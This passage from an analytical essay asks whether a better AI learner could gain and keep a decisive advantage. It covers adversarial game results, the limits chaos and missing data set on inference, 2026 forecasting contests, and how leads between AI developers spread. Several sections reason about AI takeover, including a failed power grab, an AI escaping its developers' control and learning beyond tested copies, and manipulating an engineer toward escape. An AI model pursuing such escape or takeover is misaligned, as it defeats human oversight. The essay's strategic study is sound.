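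Both tests suggest that results against passive targets exaggerate what a model could do against an opponent that responds, but neither shows by how much for the newest models. Sol was the best system in CyberArena but failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so the Astra models might do much better against live opponents. They would probably also be better defenders, since systems that were good at attacking in CyberArena were usually good at defending too.

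A CyberArena match lasts only an hour, so it measures how fast agents respond more than how much they learn from long experience. Longer contests might favour different systems. They would also test whether agents can learn an opponent's habits, which the top agent in Continual Learning Bench barely managed in poker.

### From games to conflicts

Losing a practice game does no lasting harm. KataGo's attackers could lose as many as they needed to, and AlphaZero lost to itself millions of times. But an AI that tried to seize power and failed might not get a second chance, and its attempt would warn everyone else. Some conflicts are more like games than others. A hacker can rehearse on a private copy of a target's software and try many targets, knowing most attempts will fail, while a general has no copy of the enemy's country on which to rehearse an invasion.

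The rules of a game also limit how the weaker player can respond. A person losing to AlphaZero cannot unplug it, add extra pieces or refuse to continue. People facing a hostile AI could shut it down, call on others for help or refuse to cooperate, if they recognised the danger in time. The AI would also have more options, such as looking for allies or attacking where its opponents did not expect it. Skill within fixed rules is therefore weak evidence of who would do better without them.

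AI systems outside Go are likely to have weaknesses like KataGo's. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's weakness came from practising only against a copy of itself, which never played in the way that exploits it. Language models learn from much more varied material, but people still find unusual prompts that make them misbehave. Any system could have a similar weakness if its training did not include the opponents it later faced.

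Who finds such weaknesses first depends partly on who can practise against whom. Developers can test exact copies of their own AI system as often as they like. Wang and colleagues tested KataGo this way, and a rival government could do the same with a developer's system if it stole the weights or the developer published them. The AI could practise against its opponents' software, but it could not copy the people who run that software. Developers would lose much of their advantage if the AI kept learning after it escaped their control, because it would gradually become less like the copies they had tested.

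## How much can a system learn without time and experiments?

AlphaZero could play 44 million practice games because each one took almost no time or computing power. An AI designing a new weapon or planning to overthrow a government would get far less practice. Some writers think a fast enough mind would hardly need any, because it could work out most of what matters from very little evidence. Others think much of the necessary knowledge comes only from waiting, measuring and trying things out.

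### Physics from a falling apple

The best-known case for learning from little evidence is a short story, Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008). It is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. One night, stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second. After a month and a half, people have received about 4.2 million bits, which seem to form a picture. They study it for ten years before the next one arrives. They infer from the second picture that objects are moving in five-dimensional space, and from the third how the objects accelerate. The fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

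The senders turn out to be rather unintelligent aliens whose computer is simulating humanity. People work out the aliens' psychology, talk their way onto the aliens' internet and trick someone into mixing chemicals that build tiny machines. This takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the people, so the people live about 60 billion times as fast. Yudkowsky wants readers to imagine themselves as the AI and the aliens as its makers.

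He concludes that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still think Newton's theory more likely. He adds that it might guess general relativity from the first frame if it could also see a bent blade of grass.

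Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to how much a system can learn from a given amount of data. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and on average it cannot rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Ten bits can therefore narrow 1,024 equally likely possibilities down to one, and 20 bits can do the same for about a million. Since a single webcam frame can contain millions of bits, the limit is extremely high. Reaching it would take Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every hypothesis a computer could express and gives more weight to simpler ones, but no real computer could run it. Yudkowsky would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence will never come close to the limit.

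### What three frames leave open

titotal, a blogger with a doctorate in computational physics, replied in 2023 by asking what each frame would reveal. The first rules out a vast number of possible worlds. If the apple has turned slightly by the second, the markings near its middle have moved further than those near its edge, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. The third makes it possible to compare two movements and see that the apple is speeding up. After that, each frame adds less. Once 20 frames have shown a steady acceleration, the twenty-first mostly repeats them, so the number of bits in a video greatly exaggerates how much anyone can learn from it.

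A steady acceleration is also a long way from Newton's law, which holds that all masses attract one another. Many other theories fit the same frames:

- The camera is on a spaceship that is accelerating.
- The ground pulls on everything with a constant force.
- Objects have a hidden property, like electric charge, that draws them to the ground.
- Objects naturally accelerate unless something stops them.

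To explain the apple's fall, Newton's theory requires an unseen body about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple, with its centre millions of times further away than anything in view. Occam's razor therefore favours theories that can explain the fall without such a body.

Two apples falling side by side attract each other too weakly for anyone to see them move closer, so they would even seem to be evidence against Newton's theory of gravity. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, this attraction moves each one about a billionth of a metre towards the other in ten seconds. A gentle breeze pushes them billions of times as hard. To measure such a weak force in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish needed a ball weighing about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

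The evidence for general relativity is harder still to obtain. Mercury's orbit shifts by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and the sun bends passing starlight by about a two-thousandth of a degree. Astronomers needed long records of Mercury's position to detect the shift and a solar eclipse to detect the bending. At the end of the post, titotal reveals that the post's pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics made with software that contains neither Newton's theory nor general relativity, so an AI that confidently inferred either theory from the pictures would have been wrong about what produced them.

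titotal's argument defeats the claim that three frames would give an AI good reason to believe in general relativity. Yudkowsky's wording is weaker, since he says only that the AI would be considering the theory. That is more plausible, because a mind that had explored enough geometry could write down Einstein's equations without seeing an apple at all. But it could write down countless other equations too, and it could not build anything that relied on them until it knew which were true.

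A real AI system would start with far more than three frames, because it would have read about Cavendish, Mercury and the eclipse, along with most of the other experiments people have published. titotal agrees that a real AGI would be far less constrained, and that an AI could have deduced the laws of physics much faster than people did from the same experiments. Even the people in Yudkowsky's story read the aliens' physics papers before they design any machines. How much an AI could do without gathering new data therefore depends on how much it would need to know that nobody has recorded. It might need very little to improve a familiar design, but a great deal to invent a new material or predict what an enemy general will do.

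### Twenty more days of forecast

Some predictions are impossible however much a system has read. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, base this claim on chaos theory. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially:

Error after t days = E × 2^(t ÷ d)

Here E is the error in the first measurement and d is the number of days an error takes to double. If a forecast is useless once its error reaches M, it stays useful for d × log₂(M ÷ E) days. Measuring k times more precisely divides E by k, which adds:

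Extra days of forecast = d × log₂(k)

If a forecast's errors double every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by about 20 days. Extending it by 40 days takes measurements a million times more precise, and 60 days takes a billion times. Better reasoning can't replace these measurements, because the missing information is not in the data. Quantum uncertainty also limits how precise any measurement can be.

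Weather, the usual example of chaos, is harder to predict than this formula suggests. The physicist Tim Palmer explains in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (2024) that errors in large storm systems double about every three days, while errors in single clouds double faster, and errors in small swirls of air faster still. More detailed forecasts therefore must deal with faster-growing errors. In his illustration, a computer model forecasts accurately for seven days. Doubling its level of detail adds three and a half days, doubling it again adds one and three-quarters, and so on, so even infinite detail would extend accurate forecasts to only 14 days.

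Selz, Riemer and Craig (2022), in *The transition from practical to intrinsic predictability of midlatitude weather*, used a physics-based model and 12 real weather situations to test how much more accurate starting data would extend forecasts. Reducing the initial uncertainty to a thousandth of its present level extended the forecast by only four or five days. A 90% reduction was enough for nearly all of that gain.

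A limit of about two weeks on forecasting the real atmosphere still looks likely, although one machine learning result seems to contradict it. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, adjusted the starting conditions of forecasts for 2020 until GraphCast, an AI weather model, reproduced the actual weather. The forecasts then stayed useful for more than 30 days. But finding those starting conditions required already knowing how the weather turned out. The same conditions reduced errors by at most 21% in a different AI model, so some of the adjustments were probably making up for GraphCast's own faults. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), also found that no AI weather model they tested, including GraphCast, realistically reproduced the growth of tiny errors.

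People may be partly chaotic too. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) estimates that chaos among neurons typically takes less than a second to have noticeable effects, so even a perfect copy of someone's brain would soon stop matching the original. This makes it very unlikely that an AI could foresee how one remark to an engineer would lead, through a long chain of events, to its escape.

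An AI may not need such foresight. In the online discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one reader argued that intelligence is mainly about steering events, not predicting them. A pinball player can't tell where the ball will be after several bounces, but a good one keeps it where the flippers can reach it. Others replied that steering a chaotic system takes constant intervention, and AI Impacts adds that the corrections must come faster than the errors grow. One reader concluded that a nature retreat might be enough to free someone from an AI's influence. Chaos is therefore a bigger obstacle for an AI that must hide and wait than for one that talks to its target every day.

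### Does intelligence help less with long-term plans?

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that greater intelligence is less useful for distant goals, because forecasts get worse further into the future. They distinguish work that others can judge as soon as it is finished, such as a computer program or a plan for a bridge, from strategies whose value becomes clear only after years, such as those of a company or a country. They expect AI to surpass people at much of the first kind, including hacking and parts of science. But they think that in long-term strategy, even the cleverest forecaster does no better than simple rules of thumb when predicting far enough ahead.

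Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other has AI in every role, including chief executive. They doubt that the second firm would have much of an advantage.

Barak and Edelman draw part of their evidence from the Swedish army's tests of cognitive ability. Doctors averaged 7.4 and economists 7.0, while chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7 and mayors 6.2. Yet those chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers.

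They also think long-term strategy is hard to teach by reward. If each step of a plan has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, a ten-step plan succeeds about 60% of the time and a 100-step plan about 0.6% of the time, so a learner gets very few successes to learn from on long plans. It also can't go back and retry a company's decisions from the last ten years, the way a chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move.

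AI Impacts suggests another explanation for the Swedish scores: leaders also need qualities such as charisma, and few people excel at everything. It concludes that Barak and Edelman show AI's advantage in strategy may be smaller than expected, not that it is close to zero. A long campaign doesn't require a long forecast, because a commander can plan a week ahead, see what happens and plan again. Someone who made slightly better decisions every week could be far ahead after a year. Barak and Edelman's case is stronger when the human side has equally good AI for its short-term work, as in their example of the two firms.

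### The forecasting contests of 2026

AI systems took the top two places in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, as the news agency AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). No AI had won the contest before. The forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, although he works with a company that makes AI forecasters.

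Metaculus, which runs the Cup, also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question, where zero would mean the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
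| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The difference in the summer result is so small that it could easily be due to chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so adding weaker forecasters did not help.

The tie between AI and the best human forecasters could mean that both are close to the limit of what anyone can predict, or that AI is about to overtake people. An Economist article, published in Croatian by Jutarnji list as *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), treats whether such a limit exists as the key question. If AI systems keep improving at other work but stay level with the best people at forecasting, a limit will look more likely.

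These results barely test Barak and Edelman's claim, which is about plans that last for years. A season of the Cup lasts about four months, with new questions on current topics every week (Metaculus, 2026).

The contests also leave out much of what makes planning against an opponent difficult. A forecast about an election or an interest rate rarely changes the result. But a general who learns that the enemy expects an attack in the north can attack in the south instead, and can plant false evidence to reinforce the enemy's expectation. Planners also have to judge what would happen after each action they might take, while a contest can score forecasts only against what did happen.

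Markets are a closer comparison, because other traders respond. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a start-up founder who said the company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events. Another founder reported beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them, but both had a product to promote, and founders whose systems lost money had less reason to talk.

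If the Kalshi story is true, it shows how an AI could gain a lot without seeing far ahead. Turning $35 into $2 million takes about 16 doublings, which could come from many small, short-term bets. Another 16 doublings would take the total above $100 billion, but long before then, the AI's own bets would move prices and other traders would refuse to take the other side.

### What intelligence has to wait for

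Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, discussed the limits of intelligence in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. An air force with too few planes gains little by hiring more pilots. In the same way, Amodei suggested asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much more a project would achieve if the only thing that changed was the intelligence available to it. He listed five factors that can hold intelligence back:

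- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and hardware takes time to build.
- Missing data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little evidence to choose between them.
- Complexity. Some systems are chaotic or otherwise too complicated to predict.
- Human constraints. Laws, clinical trials and people's reluctance to change all slow things down.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

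Amodei thought intelligence would gradually find ways around many of these limits, for example by designing faster experiments, though not around the laws of physics. He still expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. That would transform medicine, but five years would also give rivals plenty of time to notice and respond.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) doubts that AI systems that took over AI research would quickly become superhuman at everything else. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. An isolated laboratory could keep raising its models' test scores without making them any better at the real tasks those tests represent.

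Reed first observes that AI systems become good at what they get to practise. For most tasks, there is plenty of writing about the work but hardly any record of someone doing it step by step. He compares learning from such writing to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception because the written code is the work itself.

Reed responds to the objection that better sample efficiency would let models manage with less data by arguing that this doesn't help if the relevant data does not exist. He also thinks developers can't reliably simulate the missing practice when they don't yet understand the work. Customers and voters also reveal many of their preferences only when they make real choices. Even in programming, he notes, the people who run software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known test.

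The third objection is that an AI could know little about a job when it is deployed and then learn it very quickly. Reed doubts that researchers could develop such an ability without testing it on a wide range of real problems. This is his weakest answer, because GPT-6 Astra's results in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 show that a general ability to learn new rules can carry over to problems a model has never practised. Those results don't establish that the ability carries over to running a government or an army.

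AI companies also don't usually work like Reed's isolated laboratory. They sell their models to the public, and some, such as Cursor, retrain them on what users do, so ordinary business already exposes the models to real problems. Data about war, however, belongs to armies. Reed is fairly confident that no AI company has data that could show which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. To find out, a company would have to watch prototypes crash or persuade the Ukrainian army to share what it knows.

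### Simulation, parallel tests and mathematics

Simulation works best when people already know the rules, as in chess, or have an exact copy of the target, as a hacker may. Simulations of physical systems are limited by the measurements used to build them. For more than three decades after 1992, the United States maintained its nuclear weapons without test explosions, partly through simulations that relied on data from more than 1,000 earlier tests.

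Parallel experiments can also save a lot of time. Imagine that one of 1,000 materials has a property an AI needs, and that each test takes a month. Testing them one at a time could take 83 years, but 1,000 laboratories could do it in a month. A clever experimenter with a single laboratory might do it in ten months if one test could cover many materials at once. Each test would halve the number of candidates, and halving 1,000 ten times leaves about one. No amount of intelligence could reliably find the material with fewer yes-or-no tests, which is the limit Yudkowsky described. The AI also couldn't get its first result in less than a month unless it found a faster test.

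Mathematics needs no experiments. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found while working with the company's model Claude, according to a report in The Verge listed by AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). The hypothesis concerns a function closely connected to how prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians had tried to prove it since Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and they didn't need any measurements to do so. A mathematician or a computer can check a proof line by line, so an AI can find out whether a proof is right without waiting for anything to happen in the outside world.

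A proof found this way supports Yudkowsky's view that people overlook a great deal in the information they already have. It doesn't counter titotal's argument, because the rules of mathematics already determined whether the hypothesis was true, whereas three frames of an apple don't determine which law of gravity is true. It doesn't counter Reed's argument either, since mathematicians, like programmers, work mainly in writing and have an endless supply of problems to practise on.

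Breaking codes and finding flaws in software are the most like mathematics of the skills that matter in conflict. A new aircraft or biological weapon needs physical tests, often one after another, and winning over a population requires dealing with people who may notice what is happening. A superior learner confined to a data centre would therefore probably become a threat to computer networks well before it could equip an army or govern a country.

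## Would a lead in learning ability last?

The argument's third premise is that the better learner stays ahead. Its rivals can copy its methods, hire its researchers, steal its software or make the same discoveries themselves, all of which count as diffusion. The lead grows only if the leader improves faster than they do.

### A simple model

Imagine a leader and one rival, each improving at a steady rate by its own efforts. Let L be the natural logarithm of the leader's capability divided by the rival's. L is zero when the two are level and rises by 0.69 each time the ratio doubles. Then:

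dL/dt = Δg − δL

Here Δg is the difference between the two growth rates and δ is the rate of diffusion. The last term grows with L because a rival that is further behind has more to copy. If the two start level, the lead after t years is:

L = (Δg ÷ δ) × (1 − e^(−δt))

Suppose the leader and its rival start out equally capable, but the leader's capability doubles every six months and the rival's every nine. In three years the leader's capability doubles six times and the rival's four times, so the leader ends up four times as capable if none of its advances spread to the rival, whereas the lead levels off if they do.

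| Diffusion rate per year | Leader's advantage after three years | Highest it can ever go |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 times | No limit |
| 0.25 | 2.7 times | 6.3 times |
| 0.5 | 2.1 times | 2.5 times |
| 1 | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 2 | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |

At a diffusion rate of 1 per year, the rival ends up about four months behind and stays there, because copying makes up for its slower research. At that rate, the leader would need one more doubling a year than the rival achieves by itself to hold a twofold lead, and two more than the rival to hold a fourfold lead.

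The model could fail for several reasons. Diffusion may weaken as the gap widens. Bostrom compares the follower to a racing cyclist, who is sheltered by the cyclists ahead but loses that shelter after falling too far back. For example, a country that cannot make advanced chips gains little from the plans for a better one. The leader might also use its advantage to improve faster. If every doubling of its lead gave it more than one extra doubling a year, the lead would grow without limit even at a diffusion rate of 1. On the other hand, one successful theft could close most of the gap overnight.

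The model also doesn't include a threshold for how large a lead has to be to count as decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, suggest thinking of AI progress as a series of levels. An actor with level-30 AI might dominate everyone at level 15 but not a rival at level 29. If so, a 1.6-fold lead could be very profitable without threatening anyone's independence.

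### How long earlier leads lasted

Bostrom compiled the gaps between the United States and the Soviet Union in six technologies that both considered strategically important.

| Technology | First to have it | Months until the other did |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | 49 |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | 1 |
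| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | 60 |

These were races between two superpowers that spent whatever it took. Poorer countries took much longer, and most never tried. Leads also used to last longer. China kept the secret of silk for more than two thousand years, partly by executing people who revealed it.

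Public-key cryptography, another of Bostrom's cases, is closer to AI because it needed no factories. It lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. British government cryptographers had worked out its main ideas by the early 1970s and kept them secret. They still lost their lead within a few years, because academics found the same ideas independently and published them in 1976 and 1978.

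The American nuclear monopoly is the best-known example of a lead that might have been decisive. It lasted from July 1945 to August 1949, even though the physicist Klaus Fuchs had given Soviet intelligence details of the American bomb design. The Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium.

The United States had only about ten bombs in 1946 and did not have hundreds until around 1950, after its monopoly on nuclear weapons had ended. In May 1949 an American military committee estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who favoured threatening or launching an attack while the monopoly lasted. In 1946 the American government instead proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put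 nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin rejected the plan because the Soviet Union's opponents could have outvoted it.

The United States had a four-year lead in atomic bombs, but this did not give it control of the world. It might have if the country had built bombs faster or been more willing to use them. An AI developer could copy a new model much faster than anyone could make bombs in 1946, but a thief could copy it just as easily.

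### Can gradual progress give one project a decisive lead?

Christiano expects AI to transform the world roughly as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster. Many people who share this view infer that no single project will get far ahead. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted the forecast but argued that one project could still get far ahead. He put the chance that one AI project would gain the ability to take over the world at 30% or more.

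He thinks that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the entire world as it was 30 years earlier. For example, he gives the Germany of 1939 about a 90% chance of defeating the entire world of 1910. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between four months and three years should give the same advantage that 30 years used to. Technology companies already achieve leads of that length.

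The leader could also stay ahead without discovering more than the rest of the world combined, because it could use every published discovery as well as its own secret ones, while its rivals would have only the published ones and their own secrets. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research would, because they would involve much the same people, institutions and computer networks as today. Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery secret in the 18th and 19th centuries, but he argued that a company can keep secrets more easily than a whole economy can.

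Christiano had already answered this argument when he wrote for Grace's reading group that inventors usually have good reason not to hoard their technology. A technology is worth more the more widely people use it, so a small group normally sells or leases what it has invented. In wartime, when selling or leasing it would help the enemy, allies share technology until only a handful of blocs remain. Kokotajlo thought investors or a government could support a secretive project for about five years without sales. He also thought pooling AI research across a coalition would be harder than trade between countries, because the research depends on a few talented people talking face to face.

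In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo withdrew his main argument because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If a project has 30 secret ideas and everyone else discovers ten a year, the project is three years ahead. If the others start discovering 100 a year, the same 30 ideas put it less than four months ahead. He compares the projects to two cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind. A strong wind blowing on both cars represents published research, and if it caused most of the acceleration, the delay would shrink.

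In the diffusion model, the size of the lead depends on where the leader's extra progress comes from. Suppose the leader's progress becomes ten times as fast while diffusion stays at 1 per year. If the extra speed comes entirely from public discoveries that both sides use equally, Δg does not change. The leader is never more than 1.6 times as capable as the rival, and the rival's delay falls from four months to 12 days. If each side's private research becomes ten times as fast, Δg also rises tenfold. The rival is still only four months behind, but in those four months the leader becomes about 100 times as capable. Leaks and theft would also have to become ten times as fast to hold the lead to 1.6 times.

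Kokotajlo's correction weakens his conclusion without refuting it. In the review he still thought that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a gradual takeoff would probably have enough of a lead. He also pointed out that a company needn't defeat a government in a war if it can gain control of it through lobbying and activism. A company using this method would need influence over one state more than a technological lead over the whole world.

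### How long a lead takes to become useful

Some writers on AI use "diffusion" to mean a technology's spread to rivals, while others use it to mean adoption throughout an economy. Slow adoption can hurt the leader, because rivals have longer to catch up before the technology gives the leader much power.

In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue that AI will affect armies more as electricity did than as nuclear weapons did. Electricity is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, has many uses and depends on changes in other technologies. Factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came after they rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor. Starting from inventions of the 1870s and 1880s, armies and navies likewise took decades to adopt electric searchlights, radio, electric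 submarine propulsion and electrical controls for guns.

Ding and Dafoe disagree with earlier writers, who expected general-purpose technologies to narrow military gaps because private companies develop them and anyone can buy them. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak to take full advantage of the technology. Its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. A lead that depends on engineers, factories and power stations can therefore last for decades, although it also takes decades to build. On this view, a country with a slightly worse model but a much stronger industry might gain more from AI than the country that invented it.

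In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish improvements in AI methods from the products companies build with them and from people's adoption of those products. They expect adoption to take decades, because organisations have to change how they work and have to test AI slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous. They also think the knowledge needed to build capable models is already too widespread to contain. If they are right, a developer would usually lose its lead long before its AI had transformed an army or an economy.

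They also predicted that AI would not forecast political events much better than trained people. Professional forecasters and the best bots nearly tied in summer 2026, which is consistent with that prediction, although the bots had been far behind a year earlier.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that AI's economic effect was limited at the time because the models weren't good enough to learn on the job, not because adoption was slow. He borrows Byrnes's point that skilled immigrants fit into a new economy almost at once. An AI that learned like a person would fit in even faster, since it could read all of a company's files in minutes. An employer could also test one copy and then use thousands of others without the risk of a bad hire.

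Learning ability therefore partly determines how quickly AI systems are adopted. A system that can learn a job by itself may spread faster than one that needs a special training programme for every job. Patel's argument is strong for office work, research and hacking, where a new copy needs only a computer. It is much weaker for weapons, because even a skilled engineer can't make missiles until someone has built the factory.

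### Would the first company to solve continual learning win?

If a model's copies pooled what they learned at work, as Patel had imagined, each new customer would improve the model, and a better model would attract more customers. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, Patel asked Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella whether this would let the leading developer pull far ahead of the rest. Nadella replied that if a single model were the most widely deployed, saw all the data and learned continually, "that's game set match and you shut shop".

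Nadella attached a condition to this remark and went on to say that the world does not meet it. He was therefore not predicting, as is sometimes thought, that the first company to solve continual learning will win. Customers use several models, and he expected them to keep doing so. He thought a company might gain an advantage from its data in one field or country, but doubted that any company could do so in all of them at once. He also saw a "winner's curse" for developers, who might do all the hard work of innovation and then lose their advantage if their work was copied once. Microsoft sells access to many companies' models, so Nadella has a commercial interest in this view, but his own business also provides evidence for it. His interviewers pointed out that the market share of Microsoft's AI coding tool, GitHub Copilot, had fallen from well over half to less than a quarter in one year.

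Patel himself does not expect the first developer to run away with the market, for three reasons:

- He thinks continual learning will arrive in stages, as in-context learning did. GPT-3 made in-context learning famous, but developers were still improving it years later. He expected a company to release something it called continual learning in 2026, and human-level learning on the job to take another five to ten years.
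- Rivals will be able to work out roughly how each advance was made by using the product, and will soon copy it and improve it slightly.
- Experience brings diminishing returns. The first thousand copies working as consultants would learn a lot, but the millionth would rarely see anything important that the others had missed.

Suppose that each tenfold increase in the number of copies at work cut a model's mistakes by 20%. A company with ten times as many customers as its rival would then have a model that made only 20% fewer mistakes. This advantage would be a good reason to buy its product, but it would not make the rival helpless.

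Events in 2026 mostly fit Patel's forecast, and no company kept a large lead for long. GPT-6 Astra's jump on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in September was one of the most sudden improvements in learning yet, but by November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had a higher score on the standard set-up. Several companies' models also began to improve with practice at Earthborne Rangers within months of one another. The companies were probably already working on the same problems, so this is better evidence of parallel progress than of copying.

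Diminishing returns may be a poorer guide to conflict, because an opponent deliberately creates new problems, while the problems consultants face change slowly. In Ukraine, tactical lessons can go out of date within weeks, so recent learning matters most. A large store of old experience would be less valuable there, which makes a lead easier to lose, but a system that learned quickly from each day's fighting could keep renewing its lead.

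### Copying, theft and private experience

A rival can copy a model through distillation, without breaking into the leader's systems. It sends the leader's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that this makes catching up easier than pushing ahead, since the follower can skip much of the leader's expensive trial and error. The leader can limit distillation by blocking suspicious accounts, hiding the model's reasoning, or not releasing the model at all, which would mean giving up all sales of it.

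It is less clear that distillation transfers learning ability. Answers to a million chemistry questions contain a lot of chemistry, but they don't show how the original model would approach an unfamiliar subject. To learn that, a rival would want records of the model exploring unfamiliar problems, including the guesses it tried and abandoned, but a company that hides its model's reasoning hides those records.

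A rival that stole the weights would have the whole trained model, including its ability to learn in context. The weights of even a very large model fit on a few ordinary hard drives. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the highest level would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. In 2025, experts generally put AI companies at level two or three and thought that reaching level four or five would take much longer than a few months. AI could later help companies find and repair their security weaknesses, but it would also help thieves.

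The leader could pull ahead again after a single theft. In the earlier example, if the rival stole everything once a year but copied nothing in between, the leader would be 1.6 times ahead just before each theft and level with the rival just after it. The rival would also need enough chips to run the stolen model and enough skill to improve it.

What AI agents learn on the job can be harder to copy than their method of learning. A rival might work out in three months how a company's agents keep notes, but the notes would remain on the computers of the hospitals, banks and armies that use the agents. If the company instead trained the lessons into one set of weights, it could use them everywhere, but a thief who stole the weights would get all the lessons at once. A military system might keep its lead longest, since its owner would neither sell it nor let outsiders question it, though it would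 also have fewer users to learn from.

### Gaps between developers in late 2026

Anyone with enough hardware can run, study and retrain a model whose developer has published its weights. The best of these open-weight models come from China and remain some months behind the best American models. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked first among open-weight models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

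Epoch AI had earlier estimated that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of about seven months from 2023 to 2025. If capability doubled every six months, a seven-month lag would make the leader 2.2 times as capable. Such comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. The leading American companies also have stronger unreleased models, so their real lead may be larger.

China's shortage of computing power is harder to overcome by copying. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. If both sites ran the same model, the American site could run about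 14 copies for every copy at the Chinese site. This estimate compares only two sites, so the gap between the two countries could be larger or smaller.

This gives the United States an advantage that could outlast the theft of any particular model, but it doesn't protect one American company from another. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all have access to enormous data centres, and their best models are close enough in ability that the ranking depends on the test.

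### AI research that speeds itself up

A small gap could still become a large one if AI accelerates AI research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted different curves to past results and checked how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures of capability showed strong evidence of acceleration. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, caused the acceleration.

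Progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, has since sped up too. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI on 22 November 2026, gives the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly its models predict text they have not seen. The evaluation group METR used these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of further advances as soon as 2027.

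Loss can fall seven times as fast without models becoming useful seven times as fast. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, and the record covers only one company. If Anthropic and Google have sped up as much, OpenAI's lead in time may be no longer than before.

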